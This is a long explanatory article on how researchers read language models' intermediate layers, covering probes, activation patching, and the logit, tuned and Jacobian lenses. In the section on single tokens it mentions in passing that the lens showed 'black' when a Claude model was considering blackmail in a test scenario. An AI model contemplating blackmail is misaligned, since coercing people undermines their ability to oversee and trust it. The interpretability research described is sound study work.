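# Layer-wise representations and early readout in language models, and what probes reveal about understanding

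## What is in a layer, and what does it mean to read it early?

Layer-wise analysis of language models studies what a model has computed partway through processing a text, before it produces any output. A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017 that processes text in a fixed number of successive steps called layers. GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use often, has 12 layers, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B has 64. The state of the computation after any layer is a set of numbers that a researcher with access to the model can copy and examine. It is much less clear whether that state is an unfinished version of the model's conclusion, or how anyone could tell.

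A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding. Every layer adds something to each token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a channel that carries information between layers, and says it has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

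A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mix of material from their vectors. The feedforward part (much of the literature calls it the MLP) works on each token's vector separately. If h(l) is a token's vector after l layers, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + feedforward output

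The feedforward part receives the vector after the attention output has been added, and both parts rescale their input first (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*). Each layer only adds to the vector, so its contribution is the difference h(l+1) − h(l), and the vector at any depth is the embedding plus the contributions of all the layers so far. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. Researchers say that layers "read from" and "write to" the stream, which means only that they multiply by a matrix and add.

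After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, where the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. Such a model can at best predict which token usually follows the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack", so any better prediction has to come from the layers.

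In some recent models, "the vector after layer 20" is several vectors. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with a widened residual stream and an extra mixing step between layers. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) explains that models of this kind keep several parallel streams, merge them into one vector for each layer's computation, and then spread the result across the streams again. GPT-2 and the Llama models, which researchers in this area use heavily, have a single stream.

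### One word on its way up the stack

One test item in *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) is "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank." At the bottom of the stack, the vector for "bank" is the same one the model would look up in a sentence about a mortgage, apart from a position signal that some models add. *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (2024) starts from the premise that two uses of a word are equal after the embedding and grow apart as the layers alter them. Attention adds information from "fishing" and "rod" to the vector for "bank". This process, in which a token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it, is called contextualization. In lower layers the vector may hold a blend of the financial and river senses, and in higher layers mostly the river sense. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*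 (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes this progression for a similar text about a man with a fishing pole.

At the last layer, the model uses the vector to predict the token after "bank", which here is probably a full stop, so much of what the vector encodes there may concern punctuation more than rivers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a shift of this kind, with abstract concepts appearing in the middle layers and giving way in the last few to content closer to the imminent output. The last layer may therefore not be the best place to look for the fullest representation of a word's meaning.

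In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) placed ambiguous words in pairs of sentences, one per sense. At each layer they measured the cosine distance between the word's two vectors (0 when they point the same way, more as they diverge). In GPT-2 Small, the average distance for words with unrelated senses rose from 0.069 in the early layers to 0.215 in the middle, then fell to 0.167 in the late layers. The corresponding medians in Qwen2.5-32B were 0.38, 0.63 and 0.42. The next-token predictions that the researchers extracted from each layer, however, kept diverging through the last layer.

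These distances don't measure word sense alone. In one example sentence, "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" comes after "bank". A word's vector in these models can't reflect later words, so "river" can't explain the distance between this "bank" and the one where people deposit money. A control with reordered sentences gave much smaller distances, which rules out word order as the whole explanation but doesn't remove this problem.

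### Depth, position and training

"Early" can refer to three different time scales, and people often run them together.

One sense of "early" is depth. A forward pass runs once through all the layers, and an early state comes from one of the first layers. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) use the term "layer-time" and compare it with the time people take to reach an answer.

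In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the information it provides to later tokens stays fixed once the model has computed it, a limitation that *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) tries to lift. If we swap the two sentences to get "I see a bank. I am holding a fishing rod.", the vector for "bank" contains no information about the rod at any layer. The tokens after "rod" can still combine information from both words.

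When a model generates text, it appends each new token and processes that token from the first layer up. The lowest layers can therefore use a result that the model has already written out, which is how written step-by-step reasoning gets around the limits of a fixed number of layers. Mozer and colleagues call it a cop-out to rely on written reasoning for inferences as small as choosing the sense of a word, which people make without noticing.

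"Early" can also refer to progress through training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) used published training snapshots of the Pythia models to test how well the distance between two uses of a noun ("marinated lamb", "friendly lamb") matched human ratings of how related the uses are. The match improved sharply around steps 1,000 and 2,000 out of 143,000. By step 2,000, about 1.4% of the way through training, the smallest model was close to its final level, while the larger ones went on improving. Research on early readout is mainly about intermediate states in a forward pass through a single model, whereas training snapshots have different weights from the finished model. "Early" without further qualification means low in the stack.

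### Who does the reading

An early readout takes a result from a layer before the last. For example, a researcher can copy the vector for "bank" after layer 20 and apply a lens, which translates it into scores over the vocabulary, or a probe, which tests it for one chosen property. An engineer can also save computation by stopping the model at that layer and using the layer's prediction as the output, which is called early exit.

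The model also constantly reads its own layers early, through attention. When a later token attends to "bank" at layer 10, it uses the vector that the first nine layers have produced for "bank". *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes the resulting problem: lower layers can't use a result that emerges deeper in the stack, even if they might need it. In a schematic by Mozer and colleagues, the sense of "bank" is resolved at the sixth layer, so the five layers below can't use it at any later token. If the tokens of a follow-up question draw on "bank" before its sense is resolved, they may not get the information they need. Lepori and colleagues propose that this causes some wrong answers.

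So a researcher and the model can get different information from the same word. Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers in Llama 3.1 70B for all tokens up to some point in the text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the stack barely affected later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top, but it had a considerable effect on the prediction at the current token. The evidence is thin, since the test used about ten school maths problems. If the result holds more widely, a lens could correctly find the "river's edge" meaning three quarters of the way up the stack, where later tokens hardly use it.

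### What "incomplete" can mean

A layer's state is an incomplete representation if later layers will produce the final result but none of it, or only part of it, can be read from the state yet. This definition covers quite different situations.

The content may be absent from an early layer. Before the first attention step, the vector for "bank" contains nothing about fishing from the surrounding text, so no tool can find it there.

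Or the content may be present in a form that later parts of the model cannot yet use. Attention consists of many heads working in parallel, each on a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads can write to slices that don't overlap. Suppose layer 8 writes the river sense along one direction, and a head in layer 9 multiplies the vector by a matrix that sends that direction to zero. A probe could find the information in the vector, but the head receives none of it. Some later layer has to rewrite it along a direction that other heads do pick up. Whether information is usable therefore depends on which component reads it. The reverse happens in the late layers in the study by Scott and colleagues, where the similarity measure registers less difference between the senses even though the model's predictions differ most there.

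Finally, a layer may hold several candidate answers at once. Hu and colleagues asked models about capitals where a bigger city competes with the right answer, as Chicago does with Springfield for Illinois, and compared the two answers' scores at each layer. In OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, the bigger city scored higher in the middle layers and the capital scored higher by the end. The bigger city scored higher throughout in GPT-2, and the capital did throughout in Llama-3.1 405B. In OLMo-2, the right answer may well have been available early on, with only the choice between the two cities still to be made.

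These situations are hard to tell apart from outside. If a lens gives "river" and "money" equal scores at layer 4, any of them could be the reason. They can also occur together. The embedding of "bank" mixes both senses because it has to serve for both, so at the bottom of the stack it contains both candidates without the context needed to choose between them.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from a layer's vectors, while the model stays fixed. To find out whether layer 10 separates the senses of "bank", a researcher collects sentences with the word, labels each one "river" or "money", runs the model on them and saves the layer-10 vector for "bank". The classifier learns from most of these vectors and is tested on the rest. The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned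 weights, adds a constant and picks the label with the highest score. If both labels are equally common, guessing gets half of them right. An accuracy of 95% means that a linear probe can recover the sense from the vector, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that a vector can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later part of the model uses.

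To learn whether a model uses the information in a vector, researchers change something inside the model and watch the output. In activation patching, they replace a vector in one run with a vector from another run or layer. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three passes. The first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which gives "Paris", and saves the vectors. The second runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum run but replaces one of its vectors with one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that vector carries enough of the difference between the two runs to affect the answer.

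Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of the swap matters. Putting a vector from a good run into a spoiled run tests whether that vector is enough to restore the behaviour, while the reverse swap tests whether the behaviour needs the original vector. When an answer depends on two components together, spoiling either one ruins the answer, but restoring only one does nothing. When either component is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the answer and spoiling one has no effect. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no role.

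Scott and colleagues also patched GPT-2 Small, swapping the word's vector between paired sentences. They then measured what share of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence the vector came from. The overlap was about 0.34 for early layers, 0.79 for middle ones and 0.97 for late ones. They had chosen pairs that overlapped by less than 0.4 before the swap, so the early figure shows almost no effect. The late figure is nearly guaranteed, because the prediction after a word depends only on that word's last vector. The middle figure is more informative because it indicates that much of what determines the next token is in place well before the final layer.

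Ablation removes part of a model's computation without substituting a counterpart from another text. The researcher replaces a vector or a head's output with zeros or with its average over many texts. Using the average is a little more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the model. Lepori and colleagues cut single connections by setting the attention from one token to another to zero and rescaling the rest. Rivière and Trott disabled the heads that link an ambiguous noun to its clue word, and disambiguation got worse, most clearly in the smallest Pythia model. Ablation can understate a component's importance because other components sometimes compensate for its loss. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they made up about 70% of the lost effect. Ablation can also push the model into states that no real text would produce. Patching from a real prompt tends to do this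 less but can still do it, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem for interventions in general.

### Where partial understanding comes in

Partial understanding here means grasping some but not all of the connections needed to fully understand a sentence, fact or subject. Someone reading about the fishing rod may grasp that the bank is the edge of some water but miss that the speaker is probably about to fish. A student may follow every line of a proof without seeing why it works.

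The middle layers of a transformer may seem to partly understand a text. They may hold the clue to a word's meaning before that meaning is resolved, or hold the meaning before anything has been inferred from it. But a person's partial understanding is where she has ended up, at least for now, and she can talk and act on it. The state after layer 20 is an intermediate step that layer 21 builds on, and the model's output is computed from the final layer. Later tokens do draw on the intermediate state, though, and what they take from it can change the answer. The question is whether middle layers ever hold some of the relevant connections and lack others in a way that affects what the model does. If not, they resemble partial understanding only as a half-finished long division resembles knowing roughly what the answer is.

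## How can a middle layer be turned into words?

Nobody can tell by looking at the numbers in the vector for "bank" after layer 20 whether it relates to rivers or money. A lens turns the vector into words by applying the unembedding, which the model itself uses only after the last layer. Lenses differ in what they do to the vector before this step, and this affects what the resulting words mean.

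### The logit lens

The simplest lens does nothing to the vector beforehand. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). A researcher runs the model on a text and copies h(l), one token's vector after layer l. She then treats it as the model treats the final vector: norm rescales it, the unembedding matrix W_U gives the scores, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

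logit lens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · norm(h(l)))

The scores are called logits, which gives the logit lens its name. In effect, the lens shows what the model would predict if the later layers added nothing.

nostalgebraist tried this on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per token, and the words often made sense well before the end. After "GPT-3, an", for instance, some intermediate layers gave "enormous" or "massive". It isn't obvious that this should work, since nothing in training requires the middle layers to be compatible with the unembedding. The post offers two reasons. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so a direction that stands for "Paris" at one layer tends to stand for it at the next. And the usual penalty on large weights during training favours many small changes over a few big ones.

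The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it fails to give plausible predictions for several models, including BLOOM and some of the GPT-Neo and OPT models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model tested, the lens's top token was often the most recent word in the input.

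They also measured the logit lens's bias by comparing the probability it gives each token, averaged over a lot of text, with the final layer's average. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the two averages differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas an unbiased lens would show a difference of 0. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ by only 0.0068 bits from those of Pythia 12B, a model about 75 times its size. A token that ranks high in a logit lens reading may therefore rank high at that layer whatever the text is about.

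### A layer in rotated coordinates

nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer. This would lose no information, and the logit lens would return nonsense.

A small example shows how. Take a stream with two numbers per token and a vocabulary of three tokens, "France", "Paris" and "wine". The unembedding scores "France" by the first number, "Paris" by the second, and "wine" by the second with its sign flipped. Suppose the final vector is (3, 1), so the model answers "France". The middle layer already holds the same content, but a quarter turn clockwise from where the unembedding expects it, which means that (x, y) appears there as (y, −x). Leaving out the norm step, the scores are:

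| Vector given to the unembedding | "France" | "Paris" | "wine" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final layer: (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Middle layer, logit lens: (1, −3) | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| Middle layer, turned back: (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The logit lens gives "wine" a probability of 88%, although the layer contains nothing about wine. If we first multiply the middle vector by the matrix that turns (a, b) into (−b, a), "France" gets 87%, the same as at the final layer.

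Real layers are messier than this, but the problem does occur. Belrose and colleagues compared how the dimensions of the stream vary together at different layers of Pythia 12B, and found that the patterns differed more between layers that were farther apart. The final layer's pattern often differs sharply from those before it, which is a problem for the logit lens because it treats every layer as if it were the last. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) describes a model whose middle layers sit in a rotated frame. Rotating them back with a correction for each layer makes the computation behind a prediction visible several layers earlier than with the logit lens. Oskin built this model from specially interpretable components, so it shows that such rotation is possible but may not be typical of other models.

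### The tuned lens

In the toy example we knew the rotation. In a real model somebody has to find it, and Belrose and colleagues do so by training. Their tuned lens gives each layer a matrix A(l) and a constant vector b(l) (together called an affine map) and applies them before the unembedding:

tuned lens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l)))

Training starts with A(l) as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The researchers run the model on ordinary text, with its weights fixed, and adjust A(l) and b(l) to shrink the difference between the lens's probabilities at layer l and the model's final probabilities for the same token. They used 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses took under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. Because the lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the correct next word, learning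 facts about language that the model lacks would not shrink the difference.

The constant b(l) addresses a separate problem by standing in for the later layers' average contribution. If those layers always add roughly the same thing regardless of the text, setting their contribution to zero gives the unembedding a vector unlike any it normally receives.

The tuned lens predicted the final output much better than the logit lens in all the models tested, with much less bias. A lens trained for one layer usually works almost as well on nearby layers, and one trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat version of the same model.

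To test whether the lens relies on features the model also uses, Belrose and colleagues found the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed the same directions from the model's own vectors. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens picks up features the model depends on, but not that the words it returns describe what the layer contains at that point, because the lens is trained only to match the model's final output. Anything in layer 10 that correlates with that output will help, including information that later layers have not yet used to compute it.

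### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, uses a measurement of cause and effect instead of training. Suppose we add a tiny amount to one number in a token's vector after layer l and rerun the layers above. The final vectors of that token and every later token will shift slightly. The Jacobian is the matrix of these shifts per unit of change, with one column for each number in the layer-l vector.

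A Jacobian from a single text mixes two things: the model's general tendency to put a concept into words, and the particular use that this text makes of the concept. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average over texts and positions:

J(l) = average over texts, over positions t, and over positions t′ ≥ t, of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

They used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. The result is one matrix per layer, which takes the place of all the layers above it:

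Jacobian lens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(l) h(l)))

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the logit lens is the case where J(l) is the identity matrix. In the toy example, increasing the middle vector's first number raises the final vector's second number by the same amount, and increasing the middle vector's second number lowers the final vector's first number by the same amount. Those shifts are the columns of the matrix that turns "wine" back into "France", so the Jacobian lens finds the right correction without any training.

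*Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to compare how models register dangerous requests, describes the top words as content the model could put into words if it came to speak about it. They are not forecasts of the next token, because the average includes later positions. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

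### Present content or eventual answer

In the toy example so far, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens make the same correction. They differ once the later layers do more than turn the vector back. Suppose those layers turn it back as before and then, whenever the "France" number is above 2, subtract 3 from it and add 3 to the "Paris" number, as a model might when the text calls for the name of a capital. The final vector is now (0, 4), and the model outputs "Paris". Suppose also that half the texts are like this, and that in the other half the middle vector turns back to (0, 1), which the extra step leaves unchanged.

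A tuned lens can match the endings of both kinds of text only if it sends the France vector to (0, 4), so it shows "Paris" at the middle layer, before the model has looked up any capital. To compute the Jacobian, we nudge the "France" number from 3 to 3.01. The number is still above 2 and the extra step still moves exactly 3, so the final vector shifts only by the nudge. The matrix is the same as before, and the Jacobian lens shows "France".

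*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, explains the difference similarly. A map fitted to the final layer predicts that layer's representation from the current one, and the prediction includes associations that only the later layers will compute. The Jacobian captures what the model would become more likely to output if a concept were present very slightly more strongly, a change too small to trigger that later processing.

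The separation is clean here only because the extra step is all-or-nothing. If the later layers added "Paris" in proportion to the strength of "France", the nudge would pass through that step, and the Jacobian lens would also show some "Paris". Averaging over a thousand texts, most of which don't require naming a capital city, should weaken this effect but may not remove it.

### Patchscopes

All of these lenses return a ranked list of single tokens. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, get whole sentences by having a model continue from the vector. The procedure is a form of activation patching:

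1. Run the model on the text of interest and copy the vector of one token after layer l.
2. If necessary, transform it with some function f, for example to fit it into a different model.
3. Run a model on a separate prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about x".
4. At a chosen layer l\*, replace the placeholder's vector with f(h(l)) and let the model carry on from there.

If the copied vector goes straight to the last layer, the procedure reduces to the logit lens when f leaves the vector unchanged, and to the tuned lens when f is a trained affine map. The new possibilities come from the choice of prompt. One prompt lists random tokens, each mapped to itself (in the style of "cat → cat; 135 → 135"), and ends with the placeholder, so that the model tends to name whatever the vector stands for. From layer 10 upwards in four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, this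 method predicted the model's eventual next token better than the logit lens or a version of the tuned lens. All the methods did poorly in the first ten layers.

For those early layers, the researchers used a prompt with three names, each followed by a short description, and then the placeholder. They ran Vicuna 13B on "Diana, Princess of Wales", copied the last token's vector into the placeholder, and had the model generate a description. Layers 1 and 2 gave "Country in the United Kingdom" and layer 3 gave a country in Europe, which both fit only the word "Wales". Layers 4 and 5 gave a title held by royal women, and layer 6 gave Diana herself, with her dates and her husband's name. The descriptions fit the idea that the last token's vector takes in the earlier words a few at a time.

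But Diana's dates probably weren't all in the vector. Once the model has enough to identify her, the layers above can supply the rest from what the model learned in training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the transplant can add information. It can't add anything more from the original text, because the new prompt doesn't contain that text. A correct description therefore shows that the vector was enough for this model to produce it with this prompt.

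The same caution applies to the comparison with probes. In GPT-J, a prompt for a company's CEO produced the right name from the company's vector 48% of the time, compared with 5% for a linear probe. But the test included only facts that the model could already complete, so a vector that only identified the company would have been enough. The scoring was also more lenient for the prompting method, which counted as correct if the answer appeared within 20 tokens for any choice of the layer l\*, while the probe had one guess.

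Descriptions can also get worse for reasons unrelated to the vector. Their match with Wikipedia rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that when the vector is inserted at a higher layer, the placeholder "x" remains in the layers below and can affect the words that follow.

### How the lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six sets of prompts where the model should compute a known intermediate concept. The concept was always a single token and did not appear in the prompt or as the next word. The sets covered questions with an unstated middle step, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhyming poetry and words with typos. For each prompt, they checked whether the concept was among each lens's top k tokens at any layer, for a range of values of k.

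The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. It beat the logit lens by a modest margin on the unstated steps and the associations, and by a substantial one on the other four. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the next token was a full stop or a line break. On one question whose unstated step was "Mars", it showed the final answer, "red", from 38% of the way through the layers. The unstated step sometimes appeared further down its list.

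A lens can score well on these tests by showing the concept somewhere, even if it also shows irrelevant words, so the tests measure how much a lens misses but not how often it misleads. The interventions are more convincing evidence of whether a lens misleads. Gurnee and colleagues removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the model's vectors. In the questions with an unstated step, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. In three Claude models of different sizes, replacing one concept with another along the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the answer to match the new concept more often than using the other lenses' directions did.

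The order is nearly reversed on the task the tuned lens was trained for, which is predicting the model's output. The tuned lens does this best at every depth, while the Jacobian lens does worse than even the logit lens in most of the network. The tuned lens is therefore the better choice for early exit. But in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, its matrix had almost no effect, and its lead over the logit lens came from the constant b(l), which is the same for every input.

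Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, found a related difference between the logit lens and the Jacobian lens in the open model Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. They gave it prompts such as "Q: France / A:", to which the model answers "Paris". Adding the logit lens's direction for another capital to the last token made the model output that capital in at least 90% of cases from layer 7 onwards. The Jacobian lens's direction reached that rate only from layer 28. The Jacobian lens did better when they exchanged one country for another at the country's own token. At layer 20, its directions produced the new country's capital for 73% of pairs, compared with 2% for the logit lens's directions.

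The two directions for a given word were almost perpendicular at layer 8 and nearly parallel at the top. So in the middle of this model, "the direction for Japan" could mean either the direction that makes the model output "Japan" at the current token or the one that makes information about Japan available to later tokens.

### Ablations and an outside replication

Gurnee and colleagues varied several of the many choices involved in the Jacobian lens. They tried holding the attention weights fixed while computing the Jacobian, taking medians instead of means, and counting effects only on the current token or only on later ones. The results were fairly consistent. Measuring effects at the second-to-last layer worked slightly better than at the last, and they used that layer by default for Sonnet 4.5. Ten texts were enough to beat both other lenses, and going up to 1,000 brought modest further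 gains.

In one of these comparisons, versions that count effects only on the current token do just slightly better than the logit lens. From this, the reviewer for Anthropic drew the stronger conclusion that most of the improvement seems to come from including later tokens. This makes sense for facts that a model retrieves before it uses them. After "Michael Jordan", for example, "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear later. Gurnee and colleagues told the reviewer that even the current-token version looks better than the logit lens in earlier layers, an advantage their tests may not capture well.

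With two junior researchers, the reviewer also built a Jacobian lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 texts. The results on the six kinds of prompt were mixed:

- The multilingual and typo tests replicated.
- The association scores looked poor, but the reviewer counted this as a success, because the test accepted a single answer and related words ranked much higher than others.
- With unstated steps, swapping the intermediate concept had a weak effect, and swapping the final answer directly always worked better. The questions may have been too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose vectors are closely related anyway.
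- Poetry and arithmetic failed to replicate, perhaps because of experimenter error or a weaker model.

The reviewer considers the core claims replicated and plans to try the lens on Google's Gemini models. That judgment seems fair for the claim that the lens finds intermediate concepts in more than one family of models. It is less clear that the lens's advantage on all six kinds of prompt carries over, since the team had to write its own test sets and hadn't refined them much.

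### Single tokens and false positives

A Jacobian lens has one direction per token in the vocabulary, so it can only name concepts that have a one-token name. The lens showed the fragment "black" when a Claude model was considering blackmail in a test scenario, and "phot" for "photosynthesis". So the concepts a researcher can see depend partly on how the tokenizer splits words. Qwen's vocabulary contains Chinese phrases as single tokens, including several that mean roughly "what does this mean", for which an English vocabulary has no single token. The reviewer's team found these tokens on ambiguous lines, such as the first line of an unannounced poem.

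Gurnee and colleagues tried a remedy called the template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word, and averaged the model's vectors at the stopping point. They compared this average with those for other words to get a direction for the word. On questions with an unstated step, this lens worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as concepts got longer. But the template lens is built from contexts where the model is about to output the word, and it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

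A list of words also leaves out how the words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could reflect the claim that spiders have eight legs or a question about how many legs they have.

False positives are harder to assess because nobody has measured how common they are. Gurnee and colleagues report that they can make no sense of the top words at some positions, and they don't know whether these words are noise or content they fail to recognise. The reviewer expects many false positives and recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses, which other methods should then test. Words that make sense can also mislead. In two of Gurnee and colleagues' tasks, mentioning a concept in the prompt put it at the top of the readout at some point on most trials, almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. A word may therefore appear because the prompt mentioned it. Zahedi and colleagues found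 that a word can be readable at a token even when the answer doesn't depend on it there.

### Why an unreadable layer is not an empty one

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the Jacobian lens returns mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues give two possible explanations. These layers may not yet hold anything the model could put into words, or they may hold such content in a form that an average map to the final layer can't capture.

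The rotated toy layer shows that the second explanation is possible, and Zahedi and colleagues found something similar in Gemma. They gave the model prompts that asked for the opposite of a word or its French translation. Exchanging words along either lens's directions worked for at most 7% of pairs. But when they replaced the word's entire vector with the one from a prompt containing a different word, the model answered for the new word 80% to 88% of the time. The vector clearly encoded the word, yet at layer 4 the Jacobian lens ranked the word only about 200th at its own position.

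Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank worse. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the averaging. A country's name has much the same effect in every text, so that effect remains after averaging, while a word such as "flat", with 24 senses, has different effects in different texts until the context determines which sense applies. This complicates the study of words like "bank", because the Jacobian lens may be least reliable on an ambiguous word at the layers where its meaning is still unresolved.

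The lens can also miss information in layers where it works well. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model produced an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model respected the grammar both times, so it must have represented it in some form each time. They estimate that the words the lens finds active account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's vectors.

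In one experiment, they replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings, varied the proportions, and measured without any lens how close the resulting vector was to each of the pure cases. In the early layers, its position followed the proportions smoothly. From about 38% of the way up, it sat close to one country or the other, so something changes at around the depth where the lens starts to give sensible words. But the lowest layers already held information about which countries were in the blend and in what proportion, even though neither country ranked high in the readout there.

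## What does a probe measure, and when does it mislead?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with an adjective when the passage required one, although the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens readout. A probe suits this kind of case better than a lens, because the researcher chooses the property in advance and trains the probe on labelled examples of it. But the probe can learn any cue that happens to correlate with the label, and high accuracy doesn't show which cue it learned.

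### Training a probe at every layer

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, worked out the layer-by-layer procedure on image classifiers. The probe for layer l gives each possible label y a probability:

p(y | h(l)) = softmax(W h(l) + b)

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(correct label). This problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a false minimum. For a layer-wise study of "bank", a researcher saves the word's vector after every layer, trains a separate probe for each layer, and plots the accuracies against depth. Alain and Bengio compare these probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

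A probe's accuracy is informative only on held-out examples. A hidden-state vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe trained on 1,000 sentences has more weights than examples and can almost always reproduce the training labels perfectly, even if they are random.

Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier that, like a transformer, adds each block's output to a running total. The probe's error rate was 99% on the input, 94% after the first block and 31% after the sixteenth and last, falling at every step but one. Training pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, so the gains in earlier layers are a by-product.

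### The data-processing puzzle

In one sense, these gains should be impossible. The mutual information between a property Y and some data Z is the amount by which Z reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty before anyone looks at Z, and H(Y | Z) is what remains afterwards. If the "river" and "money" senses of "bank" are equally common, H(Y) is 1 bit. Let X(l) stand for the vectors of all the tokens after layer l. The model computes X(l+1) from X(l) and nothing else. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, such a step can lose information about Y but never add any:

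I(Y; X(l+1)) ≤ I(Y; X(l)) ≤ I(Y; text)

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues that BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads a sentence in both directions, loses no information about the sentence if no two sentences produce the same vectors. The vectors then determine the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. We know this before training any probe.

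Pimentel and colleagues treated it as a mild assumption that different texts give different vectors. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for models that read from left to right, such as GPT-2. With randomly initialised weights, different texts give different final vectors at the last token with probability one, and this remains true after any finite number of training steps. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two texts with the same vector. The proof assumes smooth components, and coarse rounding can still give two texts the same vector. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) adds that, although only one text fits a given set of vectors, it can be hard to compute which.

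The inequality applies to all the tokens together. A single token's vector can gain information because attention brings in material from other tokens. Pimentel and colleagues give the example of "love" in "love is blind", where only the context shows that it is a noun. BERT can move information from "is blind" into the vector for "love", but a left-to-right model can't, because those words come later. So when a probe reads one token at a time, some of the rise in accuracy with depth can come from a gain in information. But Alain and Bengio also found that accuracy rose at nearly every layer of a small classifier of handwritten digits, where the probes read whole layers and no such gain is possible.

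### Usable information

The information that a simple classifier can extract may rise with depth even when the total doesn't. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise. Let V be the set of classifiers that a reader is allowed to use. Then:

H_V(Y | Z) = the lowest average of −log f(y | z) that any classifier f in V can reach

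I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

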